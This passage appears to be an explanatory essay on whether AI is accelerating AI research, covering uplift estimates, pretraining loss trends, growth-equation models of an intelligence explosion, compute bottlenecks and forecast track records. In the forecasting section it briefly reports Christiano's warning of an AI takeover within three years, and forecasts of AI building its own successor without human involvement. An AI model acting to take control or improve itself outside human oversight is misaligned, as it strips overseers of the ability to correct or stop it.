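Someone who holds the bottleneck view should choose a low weight. They then have to believe either that AI has already made researchers tens of times faster or that it hasn't doubled the pace of progress, and the second is easier to believe.

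The formula also assumes that AI helps only with labour. But AI also makes training code run faster and can spot a failing run early, so a company gets more experiments out of the same chips. The more this happens, the less uplift researchers need to produce the same progress.

The doubling is the assumption that matters most. Suppose the true acceleration is 1.4, METR's figure with all developers included, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have made overall progress 1.32 times as fast. If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, algorithms must be improving about 1.6 times as fast, and the uplift needed at the start is 1.64² ≈ 2.7. That is close to Kwa's estimate from lines of code. If the acceleration is 1.9, the same steps give an uplift of about 6. METR's public evidence is therefore compatible with researchers being either three or ten times as productive.

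Cotra finds some support for the higher figure in informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff. In October, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, up from four times in March. But they voted with emoji, and METR treated the October result as very loose evidence. Even if the true uplift was well below 12, the rise suggests that staff felt a large improvement. The size of the rise means little, though, because the two polls differed in their wording, their respondents and the models they covered.

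### OpenAI's pretraining record

Many benchmarks are close to saturation, so researchers would like a measure of progress that doesn't depend on them. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Companies often express it as perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity.

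In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The change is striking because pretraining progress usually slows. Under the standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute, loss falls more and more slowly even when compute grows at a steady rate. Something besides ordinary growth in compute probably contributed to the change at OpenAI in early 2026.

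The faster pace may have a more ordinary explanation than AI assistance. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of saved-up improvements, and then used chips it already had for several larger training runs in quick succession. Loss would fall steeply for a while even if AI had contributed nothing. On this view, the later pace looks more extraordinary than it was because the slow period before 2026 was partly a failure.

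The timing favours gw's explanation, since the bend in the record comes at almost the same moment as Spud. A sudden bend also fits poorly with help from AI, which grew over many months. Both explanations can be partly true, but later data should help tell them apart. If saved-up improvements caused the change, the decline in loss should slow in 2027 as they run out.

Loss also measures only part of what makes a model capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss record in reply to Pachocki. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

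A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls therefore doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast, and broader measures of capability show no matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR proposed a reason on 5 December. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. A model could be much better at predicting text but benefit less than other models from a long chain of reasoning, so its scores would rise less than its loss suggests. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

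## Whether the gains would compound

A company that uses AI to improve its models twice as fast may stay at that pace, or the better models may also speed up each later round of research. Economists tell these cases apart with an equation that Charles I. Jones published in 1995 for technology in general. Many disagreements about an intelligence explosion are about what the equation leaves out.

### The growth equation

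In the form that Chan and colleagues use, the equation is:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software. If this year's methods get a given result with a third of the compute that last year's needed, *A* has tripled. d*A*/d*t* is how fast *A* rises, and *E* is the amount of research labour, adjusted for ability. λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find improvements twice as fast. If it is below 1, the speedup is smaller because they partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

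Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *E*^λ / *A*^β. With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as software quality, *A*, rises. When β is 1, for example, it halves each time *A* doubles. Fields that rely on human researchers can keep growing steadily only by adding more of them. Each doubling of *E* then brings *r* = λ/β doublings of *A*, where *r* is the returns to research effort.

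Full automation changes the equation because the researchers are software too. If *A* doubles because each AI researcher needs half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many, so *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. If *A* doubles because training becomes more efficient, the company gets more capable AI researchers rather than more of them, and *E* doubles only if their research ability rises in proportion. Chan and colleagues call this assumption "potentially questionable".

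Putting *kA* in place of *E* gives a growth rate of:

(1/*A*) · d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^(λ−β)

where *c* is another constant. If λ is larger than β, which is the same as *r* being above 1, growth gets faster as software improves. If λ is smaller, growth fades.

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace of software progress. The table compares this case with two others that have the same β but a lower λ.

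| | *r* = 1.39 (λ = 1.40) | *r* = 1 (λ = 1.01) | *r* = 0.61 (λ = 0.62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 7.7 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 39 months |
| All nine together | 17 months | 3.4 years | 12.5 years |
| Pace after nine doublings | 11 times the starting pace | unchanged | one-eleventh of the starting pace |

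Nine doublings make the software 512 times better in every column. With *r* at 1.39, progress is more than ten times as fast after 17 months, so progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. Two months later the equation gives an infinite value for *A*, so it must stop describing reality before then.

A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe. It implies that ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast, but they should speed it up less than tenfold because some of their work would be duplicated. The ratio of λ to β, *r*, may be more reliable than either number, but the speed of an explosion depends on λ minus β. If λ were 1 and *r* were still 1.39, progress would take about 23 months to reach the tenfold pace instead of 17.

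Progress could still surge for a time with *r* below 1, because automation would suddenly enlarge the research workforce, which the table leaves out. Suppose automation multiplied research labour by a hundred. With *r* = 0.61, progress would start about 17 times as fast as today (100^0.62), and nine doublings would take less than nine months instead of three and a half years at today's pace. By then, progress would have slowed to about one and a half times today's pace. The value of *r* determines whether an acceleration sustains itself. The size of the first jump depends on how many AI researchers arrive and whether they can all work usefully at once. Trammell's argument about parallel work gives reason to doubt that they can.

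### How well anyone knows *r*

The estimates in that example come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They counted the papers published each year on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models as a stand-in for research labour, and compared the growth in papers with estimates of how fast software efficiency had improved. Their central values of *r* for the three fields are between 1.2 and 1.9.

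These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, with the lower end just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include the threshold, so the data there are consistent with either an intelligence explosion or gains that die out.

Counting papers also misses ideas from elsewhere. Language models use residual connections, for example, which draw heavily on computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third, *r* is about 0.96. But this measure leaves out the academic research that OpenAI used, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise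 *r*.

A more serious problem is that all these data come from years when training compute was growing very fast. Some of the apparent gains from better software may have depended on models getting bigger. Estimates of *r* would then be too high for a software-driven explosion, in which the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that pretraining algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

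In an extreme case, a shortage of compute could stop better algorithms from raising capability at all. Suppose capability equals min(*A*, *T*) · *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is training compute, and "min" means the smaller of the two. If *T* stays at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. A million automated researchers could then invent much better algorithms without increasing capability. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies were building large models. If chips became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at small scale.

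Some omissions instead tend to make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and scaffolds. They also count a more capable researcher as some number of ordinary ones, even though a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

Most models of an "intelligence explosion" have a gap, because they describe AI researchers becoming more numerous but not more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two effects. In its model, better technology gives a company more AI labour from each chip and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The distinction matters a lot before full automation, because more copies of an AI system don't help with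 a task that none of them can do.

### Whether thinking can replace chips

The basic equation leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't be used to test Erdil's objection that automated researchers would have to wait for chips. Ho and Whitfill add compute in the simplest way, by making research effort depend on labour to the power ⅓ and compute to the power ⅔. If the stock of chips stays fixed, only the labour part grows, which divides every estimate of *r* by three, so values of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6. The initial burst also shrinks. When λ is 0.62, a workforce 100 times larger speeds up research 2.6 times instead of 17 times.

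That formula makes an assumption about how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, enough research labour can make up for a shortage of chips. When it is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with σ above 1, growth explodes under the usual condition that *r* exceeds 1. With σ below 1, it explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

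Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more research compute per employee. That gives a σ of 2.58, which suggests labour and compute can easily replace each other.

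Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute. A small test may not show what works in a very large model, so researchers may need experiments that grow with the company's biggest training runs. If the price of a calculation falls tenfold while the biggest model comes to need a hundred times as many calculations, an experiment at a fixed fraction of that model's size costs ten times as much. By this measure, the companies were spending a growing share of their money on experiments even as experiments became more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

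So the same purchases lead to opposite conclusions depending on what researchers need to buy. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. The first version, which measures raw compute, uses better data. But if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have reversed the result.

Neither number deserves much confidence. Both rest on only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments the same every year, but the second version needs that number to vary. The assumption also conflicts with a later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training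 runs. The first result, a σ of 2.58, fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, which put it on the other side of the threshold.

Even if σ is below 1, research could speed up a great deal before compute holds it back. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that with σ at about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast, fitting a year's progress into twelve days. The maximum speed-up falls quickly as σ falls. If labour and compute start with equal weight, it is about fourfold when σ is 0.67 and twofold when σ is 0.5. A bottleneck that rules out endless acceleration could therefore still allow an intelligence explosion or prevent one, depending on σ.

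Patel's reply to Erdil, that better software lets the same chips run more experiments, works only if small experiments are informative. If researchers need experiments at a fixed fraction of the biggest model's size, better algorithms make the experiments and the biggest model more efficient together, so a company can run only as many experiments as before. Learning to predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller tests would help. Researchers can already do this to some extent, and automated researchers might get better at it.

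### How long each round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every new idea went to work at once. As *The Singularity Has a Distribution* shows, growth can't become infinite if there is a fixed delay before each improvement helps with research. But AI might also shorten the delay. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) that the generation time, the length of each round of improvement, decides whether growth can approach infinity at a definite date. (Mathematicians call this a vertical asymptote, or singularity, because the graph climbs towards a vertical line.)

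Ord borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They run on those computers, so they now work twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

If computers take two years to double in speed, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, because a factory or a training run needs that long, the first four doublings go as before and every later one takes three months. After four years computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and from then on their speed doubles four times a year.

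Ord turns this into a theorem. Let *T*ₙ be the time that round *n* takes and Δ*A*ₙ the improvement it produces. Then *A* reaches infinity in a finite time exactly when both of these are true:

- the total *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, however many rounds there are
- the total Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … grows without limit

If the rounds' durations add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount to *A*, so *A* is still finite then. If the improvements add up to a finite total, even infinitely many rounds can't raise *A* by more than that total. But if the durations have a finite sum and the improvements add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a definite date, and *A* passes every finite level before that date.

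Larger improvements can't produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. If round *n* takes 1/*n* years, the total time is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every round produces a huge improvement. If round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, the total time is finite, and there is a singularity even if round *n* adds only 1/*n*.

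Real generation times almost certainly have a minimum, so Ord expects an explosion by default to be faster than exponential but to have no vertical asymptote. Growth without an asymptote can still be very fast. In the earlier example with three-month delays, AI improved more than two-hundredfold in nine months. A regulator or safety team would not notice the difference between that and a singularity.

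Ord suggests that an explosion might go through several phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over, the generation time drops from human speeds towards machine speeds, so the growth rate rises and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, though much faster than before. Finally, growth levels off because the algorithms, chips or training data allow no more. This could happen far below the limits of intelligence.

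The minimum time needed depends on the kind of improvement. An AI system can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but a better pretraining method takes months to produce gains, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. The fastest improvement loops can't cause an intelligence explosion on their own, because each changes only a small part of what makes AI better at research and soon runs out of improvements.

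Estimates of how much progress would happen before it levels off rest largely on judgement. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden give a software explosion about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

Ord's result also makes an explosion harder to recognise from data. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, a simple growth model would imply a singularity, but that pattern can continue forever without one. The shape of a trend also depends on the scale used. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. METR's time horizon could even become infinite without anything dramatic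 happening, if an AI system became perfectly reliable at the fairly narrow kinds of task METR uses.

### When acceleration sustains itself

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen after full automation, but AI still does only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the present loop is already strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

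They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which a doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They also estimate that *r*, which here counts compute as well as labour, is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself if those 4.5 points at least double the company's research effort, which means each point must increase that effort by at least about 15%.

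Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. If they had gained nothing from AI when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, each point added about 9% to their productivity. On these figures, doubling software efficiency multiplies research effort by about 1.5, but it would need to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

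The 9% is probably too high as an average, because the fourfold figure is likely to be an overestimate and staff time is only one input to research. If staff time has half the weight, the 9% falls to about 4%. But the value for the most recent of the 16 points may be much higher than the average, since early coding tools helped researchers much less than current agents do.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it is based on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Chan and colleagues assume that it doubles every 4.5 months, or grows about sixfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, tenfold a year, which would lower it to about 7%. So the conclusion that AI has not crossed the threshold depends on which published estimate of software progress is right. These studies also aren't fully independent,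 since Whitfill and Wu are among Cunningham's co-authors and Davidson is one of Chan's.

Even a loop that crosses the threshold might produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". If AI can improve only part of the training process, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini, progress stalls until somebody improves the rest. AI might also get rapidly better at the measurable work of optimising algorithms but improve much less at everything else. The loop would then accelerate inside the company but have much less effect on the wider economy.

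An experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible, suggests that current agents run out of ideas early. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% increase in training speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but they made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, so more copies of the same agent would add little.

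Ho and Whitfill want more experiments of this kind, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing what they discover. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* argues that these probably can't settle the matter soon, because AI systems that can't yet do all of AI research will show diminishing returns, but systems that can do all of it might not. This is a fair objection to measuring *r* with today's agents. It is a weaker objection to experiments on compute, because human researchers can show whether small tests predict what works in large models.

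The analysis so far holds the supply of chips fixed, but better AI also earns money, which companies spend on chips and data. Davidson and colleagues include these economic loops, along with research in other fields such as hardware. Their model specifies how strongly growth in each input speeds up growth in every other. Growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of all the loops exceeds 1, even if no single loop is strong enough alone. On the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56, so the other loops would have to supply the remaining 0.44.

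This makes eventual acceleration more likely than the software figures alone suggest, but the acceleration may not be sudden. Money earned from a better model has to pay for chip factories, power plants and data centres, which can take years to build. Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches a mathematical singularity within six years, but by Ord's theorem a loop that depends on construction cannot literally reach one, because the time it takes to build a factory does not shrink to zero.

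## When it is expected, and how past forecasts have fared

Forecasts made in late 2026 range from 2027 to 2040, partly because people are predicting different events. Suppose a company automates all its AI research in 2027, but *r* is below 1 and progress soon slows. Someone who predicted full automation by 2028 and someone who predicted no intelligence explosion before 2040 would both be right. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that a "timeline" might lead up to, including the first system with some particular ability, the point when people stop contributing to AI research, and a "point of no return" after which human decisions can't change the outcome.

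### What each date refers to

OpenAI's target is the least dramatic. The Information reported in 2025 that Jakub Pachocki expected AI to work at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and to do more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI announced its intern on schedule, but it had set the target, decided what counts as an intern and judged the result itself. Even the automated researcher due in 2028 would work under supervision.

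In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance in *Import AI 455* that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement (Clark, 2026). ForkLog quotes him as giving a 30% chance for 2027. Together, these figures imply that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the chance of it happening in 2028 is at least 43% (30 ÷ 70). Clark said that if his forecast proved wrong, it would mean current methods have some deficiency that human invention would have to fix.

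The word "plausibly" makes this forecast hard to score, since people could argue about what a system might have done. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* gives a version that is easier to check, in which someone tells the system to make a better version of itself and it does so "completely autonomously". Axios also called Anthropic's new research agenda on the subject "a positioning play".

The AI Futures Project, the group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded, forecasts when AI research will be fully automated. Its milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect this in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Mowshowitz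 puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Paul Christiano, who argued for gradual change in 2018, now gives some of the earliest dates for superintelligence. In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant a situation in which AI systems are in control and even a president would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen facing the US military. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that his three-year figure of near 50% assumes AI companies take no proactive steps. Christiano,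 who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is urging companies to pause, so his forecasts could prove wrong because people acted on them.

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

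Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, is much more cautious. According to Patel's summary of their November debate, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation, presumably of work in general, is 2040.

That median is fourteen years away, but there may be much less time to prepare. Erdil also thinks there is perhaps a one in five chance of an explosion within two or three years. The two figures are consistent if the likely dates form two clusters. *METR Time Horizons* explains why some people inside AI companies have thought this way. Companies are buying chips at a rate they can't sustain much beyond 2030, because by then it would cost trillions of dollars. AI might cross the threshold for an explosion while this buying lasts, but if it doesn't, many years of slower improvement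 could follow.

### Why mathematics changed Patel's forecast

Patel changed his mind largely because of how fast AI improved at mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 one reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians often care about a conjecture mainly for the ideas that come from proving it, whereas an AI company wants its model to train more efficiently, even if nobody learns anything deep in the process. Patel adds that the Transformer mostly combined existing ideas, and that an AI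 researcher he knows says researchers could have invented it two years earlier.

The comparison between mathematics and AI research is weakest on how easily results can be checked. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation and near certainty, so an AI system can try and fail thousands of times. Testing a new idea for training a large model may require an expensive experiment, especially if Erdil is right that important advances often work only at scale. AI's progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence that it will soon be excellent at speeding up code, but provides less evidence about how quickly it will find an advance as important as the Transformer.

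### When AI could finish a project that takes months

A more mechanical way to get a date is to extend the trend in METR's time horizons. If the horizon is *H* today and doubles every *d* months, it reaches a target *G* after this many months:

*d* × log₂(*G* / *H*)

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person 14 hours and an 80% success rate on one-hour tasks. A three-month project takes a skilled person about 500 hours, which is about nine doublings from one hour. If each doubling takes three months, AI would complete three-month projects fairly reliably in 27 months, by mid-2028. If each takes seven months, as METR originally estimated, the nine doublings would take more than five years.

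| Starting point, February 2026 | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hours (50% success) | mid-2027 | late 2027 | early 2029 |
| 1 hour (80% success) | mid-2028 | early 2029 | mid-2031 |

A single new model can change these dates. Todd estimated from other benchmarks that Mythos Preview, which followed two months later, would have an 80% horizon of about six hours. Starting from that estimate moves the mid-2028 date to late 2027.

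*METR Time Horizons* expected the fast pace to be temporary. Companies had been rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning, and they can't keep doing so once it makes up a large share of their total compute. The author's best guess was that the slowdown would come in 2026 or 2027. Todd describes an argument that horizons should instead grow faster and faster, because a system that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. One of Todd's readers objected that becoming good at tasks lasting weeks doesn't make a junior programmer able to direct a huge project for years.

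Even a perfect extrapolation of time horizons would not show when AI research will be automated, because nobody knows what horizon that requires. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds even to automating a company's coding. Kokotajlo had assumed that automated coding would need an 80% horizon of three years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he cut this to one year in April because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

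Events have also happened in an unexpected order. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that AI would roughly double the speed of companies' research when horizons reached about six months, in early 2028. METR's estimate suggests that the pace of Anthropic's overall progress had already doubled by October 2026, when the longest horizon METR had reported was at least 16 hours. Either that estimate is too high or AI can speed up research a lot before it can handle long projects alone.

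### What researchers expected in 2025

The interviews that Field and colleagues published in March 2026 show how researchers reasoned about the path to automation a year earlier. The 25 participants were seven researchers from frontier AI companies, four who had previously worked at one, nine academics, three from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits. Field and colleagues found seven participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. One author identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted participants' positions into categories for some of the results.

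Seventeen participants described roughly the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about how long this would take. Company researchers mostly saw a clear route through incremental improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would need conceptual breakthroughs. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but in 16 interviews participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often citing compute as the constraint.

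The study gives no consensus date, and a sample like this couldn't support one. The milestones that participants named are more useful. One company researcher said to watch for a 40-hour time horizon, which was then perhaps five doublings away. At seven months per doubling, AI would have reached it in mid-2028. Todd estimates Mythos Preview's time horizon at about 40 hours at a 50% success rate, so AI may have reached the milestone in spring 2026, though METR's tests couldn't confirm it. A nonprofit researcher suggested watching for a tenfold uplift, and Anthropic's staff reported more than that in their informal October poll.

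Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep AI of this kind for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep it internal, outsiders may not learn that a forecast has come true until months later.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known forecast with enough detail to check is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain fully automates its coding in early 2027, and the resulting acceleration leads to superintelligence by the end of that year.

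*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened, and estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff shifted that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

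The 65% combines very different results. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. AI's help with research was also behind schedule. The leading American companies were within about two months of one another, whereas the scenario gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months.

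The average pace also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Counting all 15 numerical predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them were about compute, which grew mostly as expected, so the group averaged by category to keep compute from dominating. Progress on coding time horizons was slightly ahead of a central run of the group's 2025 model, but only 66% of the pace shown on the group's published graph, because the graph contained an error.

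Outside scorecards are similarly open to interpretation. *AI 2027 Tracker* followed 53 predictions for a year and found 27 (51%) confirmed, ahead or on track. Only four were behind, and the other 22 were either "emerging" or not yet testable.

The group's own expectations have changed several times:

| When | What the group expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario: automated coding in early 2027, superintelligence by the end of the year |
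| Early 2026 | Automated coding in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland), with superintelligence one or two years later |
| April 2026 | Automated coding in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | An even chance of fully automated AI research before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Fully automated AI research, probably in 2027 (all the authors) |

The last change followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given an effect that large by November under a 4% chance.

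*AI 2027* projected that AI would be speeding up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. If software and compute normally contribute equally to progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 implies a software speed-up of about 2.4. But METR's lower estimate, which includes all developers, implies a software speed-up of only about 1.6. In that case, the actual speed-up would be about the same as in the scenario or slightly smaller.

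Other parts of the scenario seem to be behind schedule. In a central run of the group's 2025 model, AI could complete coding tasks that take people about three working weeks, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. If task length starts at Todd's figure of six hours for Mythos Preview and doubles every three months, it would reach only about one working week by then. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $2.5 trillion in 2026, well above the $1.4 trillion that Anthropic hoped for when it went public.

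Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get new dates. They got late 2027 by extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out, and mid-2028 by extending staff's estimates of their own uplift from AI. Keeping only the runs of their existing model that match METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. That date is the least reliable, because the model had just made a large error and only a small fraction of its runs matched. The date moved later when they also required the runs to match an earlier, smaller speed-up in May.

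### How far to trust the dates

Most early forecasts of an intelligence explosion predicted it too soon. Good thought in 1965 that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The novelist Vernor Vinge predicted a singularity between 2005 and 2030 (Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*), a period that has four years left.

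Recent forecasts have been both too high and too low. Forecasters surveyed in 2025 expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn about half as much as they did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Two years later, a scorecard of his essay *Situational Awareness* lists that prediction as unresolved. It lists AI revenue as $60 billion a year by the most generous count, well short of the roughly $100 billion he predicted.

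Even forecasts for a single year are often wrong. The annual State of AI Report, written by people who follow AI for a living, has graded 69 of its own predictions, made between 2018 and 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so a third failed outright. A low hit rate isn't necessarily a sign of bad forecasting, since someone who predicts only obvious things can score 100%.

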